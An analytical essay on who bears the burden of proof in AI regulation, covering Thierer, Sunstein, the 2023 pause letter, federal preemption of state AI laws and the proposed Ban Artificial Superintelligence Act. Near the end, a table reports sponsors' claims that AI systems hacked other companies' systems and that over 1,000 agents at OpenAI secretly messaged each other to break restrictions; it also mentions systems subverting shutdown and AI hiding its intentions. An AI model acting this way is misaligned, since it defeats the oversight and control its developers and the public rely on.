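Thierer allows exceptions, such as government restrictions on uranium and bazookas, and he thinks human cloning calls for prudence. He argues in his book that precaution can be justified when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front blog, he wrote that autonomous weapons already meet this test but that the "vast majority" of AI technologies do not.

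It is unclear whether superintelligence meets this test. The people who fear it expect physical, irreversible and catastrophic harm, but nobody agrees on how probable that harm is or when it might come. The book describes harm that is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", which suggests that all four conditions must hold. In the essay, Thierer joined a similar list with "or", so one condition would be enough. If all the conditions must hold, superintelligence stays under the ordinary rule until the danger is close, but if one is enough, it may already be an exception.

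### How AI inherited the rule

Chatbots are software, so AI companies started out under the same default. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but did not make them wait for approval. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and soon signed another order meant to secure American dominance in AI. In spring 2025 Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, asked a House committee to treat AI as lawmakers had treated the internet in the 1990s and to temporarily freeze new state rules (*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2025). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department formed it the next month.

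The liability rules fit AI less well. Section 230 protects a company from responsibility for what other people write, but it is doubtful that this covers answers a chatbot composes itself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using its chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. New EU product liability rules that expressly cover software apply from December 9, 2026.

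States have gone further. California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

| State law | Main duties on the largest developers |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
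| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that no state had previously required annual independent audits of these companies.

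California's law has changed the default only partly. A developer must publish its reasons for thinking it can manage catastrophic risks, so it now bears a burden of production that software firms did not have in 1997. But it can still release a model if officials find those reasons weak, so it doesn't bear the burden of persuasion that a drug manufacturer does. The Illinois audits will go further, because an outsider will check the company's claims about itself.

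Some critics of state regulation do not object to these duties. Sebastien Laye, an AI entrepreneur, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* that the states were abandoning the permissive approach that had helped the internet grow. But he recommended that the federal government require the largest developers to publish safety protocols, report critical incidents promptly and protect whistleblowers, which is close to what California did. He objects mostly to broader state laws, such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, and to having fifty sets of rules.

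### A market that law made

People often defend the software default by saying that government should leave the market alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the idea behind this defense in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). The title refers to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. Critics usually say that the justices imposed their own politics, but Sunstein thought their deeper mistake was to treat the market as a natural state of affairs and use it as the baseline for judging what government did.

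Law shaped the bargain between a baker and his employer even before New York limited bakers' hours. Property law let the owner keep the baker away from the ovens unless the baker accepted his terms, and contract law governed the agreement once he did. The limit on hours changed legal rules that already favored the employer. When the Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage in 1937, it described the lack of one as in effect "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". The Court was now using a living wage as the baseline, so a market without a minimum wage looked like government help for employers.

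Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, argued that Sunstein had the history wrong: the justices of that period neither saw the common law (the law that judges develop case by case) as part of nature nor set out to protect the existing distribution of wealth. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply: Lochnering*, answered that he had not written legal history, and called Bernstein's article valuable but incomplete. The point about baselines doesn't depend on what the justices believed, because courts and legislatures had made the rules of property and contract either way.

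AI has no government-free starting point either. *Market Design for AI* (2026) lists three open questions in copyright law: whether training on protected works infringes copyright, whether a model's output does, and whether anyone can own that output. If developers may train on a novel without permission, they get something valuable for free; otherwise, the novelist can charge them or refuse. The two sides cannot bargain until the law settles whether the developer needs the novelist's consent, so the question can't simply be left to the market. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company then settled for $1.5 billion, which *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) calls the largest known copyright recovery.

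The liability rules support Sunstein's point even better. Under the common law, publishers can be liable for libel, and Congress had to pass a statute, Section 230, to protect online services. The hands-off internet therefore depended on an act of government. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general principles of tort and contract can handle AI and that lawmakers should avoid rules written for particular technologies, but that argument would also count against Section 230.

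Government also affects how much computing power each laboratory has. Since 2022 American companies have needed a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, so those sales, like sales of medicines, are prohibited unless the government approves them. At home, Virginia and many other states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and in 2025 the Department of Energy offered sites on its own land for AI data centers. Calling today's pace of AI natural therefore treats the effects of these policies as natural. The 1997 framework also combined a hands-off default with government involvement. It noted that government had helped to finance the early internet, and Clinton's memorandum told officials to seek new copyright treaties and a uniform commercial law for online trade.

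So Sunstein's argument refutes the claim that the current rules for AI are neutral because government stays out, but it doesn't establish which rules we should have. A review in the Claremont Review of Books complained that Sunstein never justifies his own preference. That may be unfair to his other work, but the baseline argument doesn't supply a justification. Prohibiting superhuman AI would also depend on law, and more obviously than permission does. Sunstein is a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, and Thierer quotes his warning against averting one catastrophe by steps that create others. Someone can accept all of *Lochner's Legacy* and still think that AI companies should not have to ask permission.

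### Thierer's best reply

Thierer can accept that law makes markets, because permissionless innovation doesn't require a market without law. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he wrote that the principle's defenders rarely want to abolish any law or agency, and that most of them mean something like "don't rush to regulate". Courts would still award damages, agencies would still recall dangerous products, and consumer protection law would still apply. He opposes prior restraint, which means stopping an activity before it has caused harm.

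The reply is that a court hearing a case after an accident knows what went wrong, whereas an official writing a rule beforehand has to guess. The official may forbid something harmless or miss the real danger, since some failures appear only in use. Mistaken rules also tend to last. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated.

This is a good argument for most software, where a company can fix a mistake and pay for the damage. It is weaker for harms that nobody could repair, which is why Thierer allows exceptions. But if officials must wait until a catastrophe is probable and close before using those exceptions, they may lack the staff, legal powers and information to prevent it. Winter and Bullock, who also oppose heavy regulation now, think building this capacity takes years and want governments to start immediately.

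Thierer's reply also depends on people being able to get a remedy after they are harmed, and American law has made that harder when software causes the harm. Section 230 blocks many suits, and the courts' view of software makes others hard to win. His book recommends keeping Section 230's protection for online intermediaries. If lawsuits are to replace approval for AI, injured people need a realistic chance of winning them. Strict liability for AI developers would provide that chance without requiring developers to get permission before a release, so people who accept Thierer's case against prior restraint have a reason to support strict liability.

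## The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 attempt to freeze state AI laws

In the 2023 pause letter, people who feared AI asked laboratories to temporarily stop training stronger models. Two years later, as states began to write their own rules for AI, supporters of the software default asked Congress to block them for a fixed number of years, and the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most laws on AI. Neither moratorium took effect, but Congress is still debating versions of the freeze on state laws.

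### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted an immediate, public halt on training that covered "all key actors" and that outsiders could verify. If laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then check. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

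The letter does not define a measure of a system's power. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the amount of computation used to train it, so a rival could compare test scores afterwards but could not be sure beforehand whether a planned model would be more powerful than GPT-4. A law based on the letter would have needed a threshold that a company can check before training, such as the number of calculations in a training run. The letter called for a pause of at least six months and set no maximum.

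The pause letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computing power behind the most advanced models grows. The signatories replied that this point had arrived. OpenAI and the signatories therefore agreed that a limit might become necessary but disagreed about when.

By May 5, 27,565 people had signed the letter. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generator company Stability AI, and three researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory also signed. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

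No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he also complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where to pause. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and reported in December that the largest version beat the previous best scores on 30 of 32 standard tests. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The same month, seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release, but did not promise to stop training.

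GPT-4 was still the strongest public model when the six months ended, so someone who followed only product releases might have thought the laboratories had complied.

### The ten-year freeze

In May 2025 House Republicans wrote a freeze on state AI laws into a large tax and budget bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have enforced criminal laws, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI. So a state could have loosened its AI rules but not tightened them.

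The House's ban on enforcement covered laws that states had already passed, such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. It therefore went further than the pause letter, which would have left existing models on the market. A closer equivalent in 2023 would have been an order to withdraw GPT-4, which is what people who wanted to roll AI back had in mind.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the freeze, which took up very little of the roughly thousand-page bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she had.

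The Senate needed a different version, because a budget bill that passes by simple majority may contain only provisions that affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the freeze to broadband money, at first to the government's whole $42 billion program. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, he limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funds, so a state could keep its laws by refusing the money. Critics feared that the wording still put the larger sum at risk.

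On June 29 Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to cut the proposed freeze to five years. They also exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have undone much of the exemption, since a company could have challenged a child-safety law in court as disproportionate.

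Blackburn withdrew her support a day later and moved to delete the freeze. The Senate did so by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Cruz himself voted for deletion once he had lost, so more senators supported the freeze than voted for it. But opposition outside the Senate was broad. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the House version, and 17 Republican governors had urged the Senate to drop its own.

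### From an executive order to a bill without an end date

Supporters of the freeze tried again that autumn. In November, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress did not pass one, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same matter, requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law already conflicts with the state's. The order therefore relied on pressure. It created the Justice Department's task force and revived Cruz's method by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

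The pressure had some effect. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the threat to broadband funds helped persuade Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the onerous laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. But the number of AI bills in state legislatures kept growing.

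In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with groundbreaking cyber abilities, had motivated her to join.

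The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have left state laws on the use of AI in place, but overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In 2025 the House had offered nothing to replace the state laws it wanted to suspend, whereas the draft proposed federal duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including publishing safety frameworks, and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

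Many objected anyway. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

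Obernolte and Trahan followed up in July with a narrower bill, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply general laws. But the preemption section no longer has a three-year limit or any other end date.

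The bill doesn't say what "new" in that phrase is measured against. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the existing California law and the New York and Illinois laws among the clause's targets, which suggests that the word doesn't spare laws already in force, though a reader might think it does. On that reading, an obligation is new if the federal act doesn't already impose it, however long the state has done so.

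Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. On November 19 Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act does and override weaker ones. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party can't wait until the 2028 election to act. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any bill must still get past President Trump, and thinks the threat of a veto will push Congress toward light regulation. So far, Congress has not frozen any state AI law.

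These are the main proposals side by side:

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | House provision, May 2025 | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Enforcement of most state laws on AI | State laws on the development of AI models | State duties on developers to disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks |
| For how long | At least six months | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
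| Whom it binds | All AI laboratories | States and local governments | States and local governments | States and local governments |
| What ends it | Not stated | The date, or an earlier act of Congress | The date, or an earlier act of Congress | An act of Congress |
| Who must justify what | Laboratories must show that stronger systems are safe | States must persuade Congress to lift the freeze early; after ten years, its supporters must argue for renewal | The same, after three years | Anyone who wants stricter state rules must persuade Congress |

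### Both camps say they are buying time

The signatories wanted six months to write safety protocols, and hoped that a long "AI summer" would let society adapt to the systems it already had. Supporters of preemption also want time. H.R. 5388, a 2025 House bill (text on congress.wiki), calls for a permissive national framework "for a defined period", so that companies don't face different rules in every state while the government develops national ones.

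Opponents of either halt reply that it would come too early and stop people from learning. Nora Belrose made this case against the letter, arguing that researchers who try to make AI do what people intend need to test methods on real models and correct what goes wrong. A pause would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker systems, which in her view they could already control fairly well. She pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study and, she thought, produced mostly theories that did not hold up.

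Her argument also applies to legislatures. Lawmakers learn what is wrong with a rule by passing it and watching it fail, and a state can test one on fewer people than Congress can. If every state had to wait ten years, the legislators of 2035 would start without that experience. By Belrose's figures, chips would by then deliver sixteen times the performance for the same price.

An essay in Lawfare argues that state laws aren't experiments, because an experiment has a hypothesis, data and an end, whereas laws without an expiry date tend to stay on the books. That is a fair criticism of many statutes. Colorado did rewrite its act within two years, but lawsuits and federal pressure make it a poor example of a state learning from results. The obvious remedy would be to put expiry dates in state laws, which doesn't require a federal freeze.

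Both camps also think that a partial halt would fail. The signatories wanted all key actors to pause because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Trump complains of a patchwork of state laws because a developer that sells nationwide has to satisfy every state. Belrose objected that a pause limited to some countries would push researchers and computing work into countries with looser rules.

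In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because America would lose its edge over China. He added that companies were free to slow down if they wanted to, as NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports. Johnson was also Speaker when the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. His positions are consistent if he believes that government must justify restrictions but companies need not justify building. Someone who puts the burden of proof on builders can just as consistently want a pause on training and oppose the freeze on state laws. It would be inconsistent to argue that temporary halts are wise in general because they buy time, and then reject the other side's proposal because it is a halt.

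Belrose claims that the burden falls on advocates of a pause because governments don't pause most new technologies. By the same reasoning, the burden falls on supporters of preemption, because Congress doesn't bar states from regulating most new technologies for ten years. American courts have a similar presumption. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court assumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless that is its "clear and manifest purpose". The presumption helps courts interpret unclear statutes, but it does not prevent Congress from preempting state law explicitly.

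Supporters of preemption can answer that Congress has often preempted state law, for instance when it deregulated airlines in 1978 and barred states from setting fares. As in the dispute over the pause, what counts as the status quo depends on which precedents people choose for AI.

### Stopping a company and stopping a legislature

A pause on training restricts what companies may do, while a freeze on state laws restricts the states' power to regulate others, so anyone who presumes in favor of liberty will find the freeze easier to accept. But the freeze also prevents voters from getting the rules they want from their state government, and they may value that ability as a liberty of their own. Voters would still have a say through Congress, which would impose the freeze and could lift it. The laboratories could have lobbied against a government moratorium on training, but they could not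 have lifted it.

The two halts also differ in what it takes to enforce them. If a state sued a company under a law that Congress had preempted, the company would cite the federal statute and the judge would dismiss the case, with no need for inspectors. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same online debate as Belrose, explained in 2023 why a long pause on training is much harder to enforce. He started from an estimate that about 10^24 calculations, which then cost roughly $1 million, should eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so he reckoned that even if governments made chips ten times as expensive, about a decade of progress might cancel the increase. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

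That counts against a pause lasting decades, but much less against the one proposed in the letter. In 2023 only a handful of companies could afford to train a model stronger than GPT-4, so a government could have identified them and asked to see their records.

The parallel between the training pause and the freeze on state laws seems weakest on reversibility. If Congress regretted a freeze, it could quickly lift it and legislatures could start work again, although people harmed by AI in the meantime might have lost their chance of a remedy, and companies would have built their products around the absence of rules. Laboratories could likewise resume training after a pause, but if they trained a system that escaped human control, nobody might be able to correct the mistake. This favors a pause on training over a freeze on state laws, provided that the danger is real and the pause would reduce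 it.

Supporters of the freeze can accept this and still say that state laws do little to prevent such a disaster, since California's law, for example, does not let officials block a model. This is partly right, but if state laws would have exposed a dangerous model in time, a freeze on them would contribute to the irreversible harm. That depends on how much outsiders would do with the published information, and on whether federal duties replace the state ones. The objection is therefore stronger against the 2025 provision, which had no federal substitute, than against the 2026 bills.

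### Would a temporary halt end?

Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but he thought a temporary moratorium would be extended "by default". He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI indefinitely, which he defined as imposing legal limits with no fixed end that delay its spread by more than ten years.

Barnett's main reason is that nobody knows how to prove strictly that a new AI system is safe, because it might hide its intentions even from people who inspect it closely. If a pause lasts until someone can, six months will not be enough, and decades may not be. Better chips would accumulate in the meantime, making the pause more dangerous to lift the longer it lasted. Other groups, such as workers afraid for their jobs, would find their own reasons to keep it. His example is Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear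 plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then made the suspension part of a plan to close all of them.

The wording of the letter makes this a reasonable worry. The signatories asked for "at least" six months and for protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and a government that took both phrases literally might never have ended the pause. But some of the earlier moratoria that Barnett lists did end. In 1974, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and resumed after agreeing on precautions such as sealed laboratories. The US government suspended funding for certain gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017. Bans on human cloning and on nuclear tests in the atmosphere have lasted. Laboratories could meet the biologists' conditions, but no experiment will satisfy someone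 who thinks that cloning is wrong. A pause on training would be more likely to end if the condition were passing a list of tests rather than proving safety.

Supporters of a freeze on state AI laws, including Adam Thierer, have offered the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a model. Congress passed it a year after President Clinton's framework for internet commerce. For three years, states could not introduce taxes on internet access or tax online sales more heavily than other sales, though they could still charge ordinary sales tax on online purchases. States that already taxed internet access could continue, and a commission was to study internet taxation during the pause.

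| Year of the law | The moratorium then ran until |
|---|---|
| 1998 | October 2001 |
| 2001 | November 2003 |
| 2004 | November 2007 |
| 2007 | November 2014 |
| 2014 and 2015 | Successive short extensions in spending laws |
| 2016 | Permanent |

The three-year moratorium became permanent after about 17 years, which fits Barnett's prediction better than most of his own examples do. The 2016 law also made it stricter by requiring the states that had kept their old taxes on internet access to end them by mid-2020, which cost those states several hundred million dollars a year.

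However, the act did not, strictly speaking, continue by default. It had an end date, and it lapsed twice when Congress did not renew it in time, for about five weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003. Congress had to vote each time to bring it back. Congress kept renewing it because people's baseline had moved. An internet without access taxes was a temporary experiment that needed defending in 1998, but within a few years it was normal, and supporters of the moratorium could describe its end as a tax increase. In 2007 the House approved a seven-year renewal with no votes against.

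Commercial spaceflight has a similar history. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration for eight years from writing most safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft, so that the industry could gain experience first. Later Congresses extended the ban until 2028.

Both were limits on government, and in each case a small number of companies gained a great deal from renewal and could lobby for it. A freeze on state AI laws would have the same kind of support. A pause on training would not, since some of the richest companies in the world would want it to end, while its benefits would be spread across the public. Barnett's prediction may therefore apply better to the freeze on state laws than to the pause he was criticizing. Germany is a reason for caution, because its power companies also had a strong interest in ending the suspension but lost after a major accident changed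 how voters saw nuclear power.

Renewal also doesn't show that a moratorium was a mistake. Congress may have kept the tax moratorium because people liked untaxed internet access and the states managed without the money. Barnett must also show that an extended AI pause would do harm, which he argues from the lost prosperity and the policing a pause would require.

The FRONTIER Act bill would limit how long the government could suspend work on an AI model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final order after at most 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the developer asked for a hearing on the provisional order, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported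 it.

A state legislature that wanted to add its own reporting duty would get none of these protections. Congress would have no deadline for reconsidering the preemption, and no official would have to show that it was still necessary. An end date in that section would shift the burden to supporters, who would have to argue for renewal, as the internet companies did. Trahan's floor would make an end date less important, since states could keep stricter rules, but someone would have to decide which rules count as stricter.

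## The proposed prohibitions of superintelligence in 2025 and 2026

The suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act bill would lapse unless the government renewed them. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, instead calls for a prohibition that would stay in place by default. It would cover the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that development will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the statement, and so did political opponents such as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

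The 2023 pause letter mentioned a length of time, but this prohibition would have no end date. It would stay in force by default, and nobody would have to show each year that superintelligence was still dangerous. Builders would have both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. The standard is also unusual because good evidence would not be enough if many scientists remained unconvinced, and a builder who convinced all of them could still fail to get the prohibition lifted if the public did not want superintelligence, however safe it was.

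The wording of the signatories' rule matters a great deal. The opposite rule would allow no prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be disastrous, and strong public support for a ban. Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want such AI never to be built, or built only once it is proven safe. But scientists disagree about the danger, so the laboratories would carry on under this rule, whereas the same disagreement would stop them under the signatories' rule.

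In October 2025 no country banned superintelligence, so the law permitted its development. The Statement on Superintelligence, released that month, set conditions for lifting a prohibition, but these would put the burden of proof on builders only after the signatories had persuaded legislatures to enact one.

### Tegmark and Ball on who goes first

The next month Max Tegmark, the institute's president, debated the proposal on the podcast Doom Debates with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark wanted government to treat AI companies as it treats drug makers, requiring them to satisfy independent experts that a system was safe before selling it. On this view, a separate ban on superintelligence would hardly be necessary, because no company can currently show that it could control such a system.

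Ball thought that AI has too many uses for a single approval test and that "superintelligence" is too vague a term to put in a law. He wanted government to write rules for particular dangers it had identified and leave the rest to liability and experience. He feared that if a company had to prove its system safe in general, officials could hold up useful products for many reasons.

Ball had also criticized the Statement when it came out. He asked how scientists could ever agree that superintelligence is safe if nobody may build it to find out. Somebody would need permission to build it first, probably an institution under government control, and he thought giving one institution such a powerful technology would be dangerous in itself.

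The comparison with medicines only partly answers this. American law stops a company from selling an unapproved drug but lets it make and test one, first on animals and then on a few volunteers. People who fear superintelligence think the danger could begin during testing, so a rule about sales would come too late.

Nuclear reactors are a closer match, because an American company needs a permit before it starts building one. The company can use physics and engineering calculations to argue that the reactor will be safe. So people can argue that something is safe before it exists, if they understand it well enough. They don't yet understand AI that well, which is a reason to expect a prohibition on Tegmark's terms to last a long time. Whether that counts against the prohibition depends on how likely disaster seems, and Tegmark thought disaster far more likely than Ball did.

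Ball's approach also has a weakness, because a government that must name a danger before it can act will tend to act on dangers it has already seen, and it depends on the companies to tell it about many of those. The most ambitious American bill on superintelligence lists six dangers, and that list has caused its sponsors the most trouble.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. The Senate version is S. 5493. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second covers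 a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first definition sets a much lower bar than the Statement on Superintelligence, since an AI that equaled people at many tasks would qualify even if it beat them at none. On the day of the announcement OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that roughly equals humans at most cognitive work. If Astra did count, the summary's definition arguably covered a product that had just gone on sale.

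Other descriptions of the bill define superintelligence differently. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the system must exceed human cognitive ability. Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* transcribes remarks in which Casar describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off. A chess program exceeds human ability at one task but anyone can switch it off, while a computer worm may be impossible to recall although it has no general intelligence. The choice of definition matters a great deal because the penalty is prison.

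The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The sponsors' summary does not include the Statement's two conditions, so a company that convinced every scientist and most of the public would still need Congress to change the law.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has written safety rules. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that companies would then have to submit their plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a model to the public. This would replace the default for software with something close to the rule for medicines. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the department's secretary could decide what counts as advanced AI and move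 the threshold as the technology changed, and would have full access to laboratories' computers and buildings.

Since the pause would end when the department finished its rules, whoever ran the department would largely control how long it lasted. A president who wanted faster AI could appoint a secretary who issued lenient rules within months, while one who wanted no further progress could leave the rules unfinished. Sanders had included a similar condition in a March 2026 bill to stop the construction of new data centers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would keep the moratorium in place "until legislation is enacted" that protects the public from AI, so a deadlock in Congress would prolong it.

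A person who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Wilkins also reports that employees could be banned from working in the industry for ten years.

Some people in the industry support the bill anyway, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. After the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence to lead the new majority's agenda. But Trump would still have to sign it, and in September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence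 wins".

Trump treats the status quo as a race that America is leading. On this view, a ban in one country would not preserve the status quo, because China would catch up while American laboratories waited. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would not depend on them.

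### Models that already have the traits

The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Having one of the six listed traits would be enough. Del Schlangen made the main objection to this clause in the magazine Reason in November 2026: by the sponsors' own account, it would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors had said in a press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list.

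The sponsors' other statements strengthen the objection. The next table compares four of the listed traits with what the sponsors have said about existing AI, mostly in an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Listed trait | What the sponsors said about existing AI |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Today's models can automate research to build smarter AI |
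| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | People have used AI to create new viruses, so AI could help to make bioweapons |
| Deceiving humans | More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI sent each other secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, which it took nearly two weeks to discover |

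A fifth trait is a system's ability to modify its own functions. In their announcement, the sponsors also promised to ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

Weaker models may also have some of these traits. A chatbot that bluffs in a game of poker deceives a human. A coding assistant that edits its own settings file modifies its own functions, at least on a literal reading. Courts generally interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor, so a judge might well read the list more narrowly, but an engineer who risks 20 years in prison is unlikely to rely on that.

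Schlangen pointed out that the penalties also cover reckless violations. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, so a developer who trains a strong one knowingly takes some risk that it will have a listed trait. The ban also applies to possessing or funding such a system, and to using it only inside the company.

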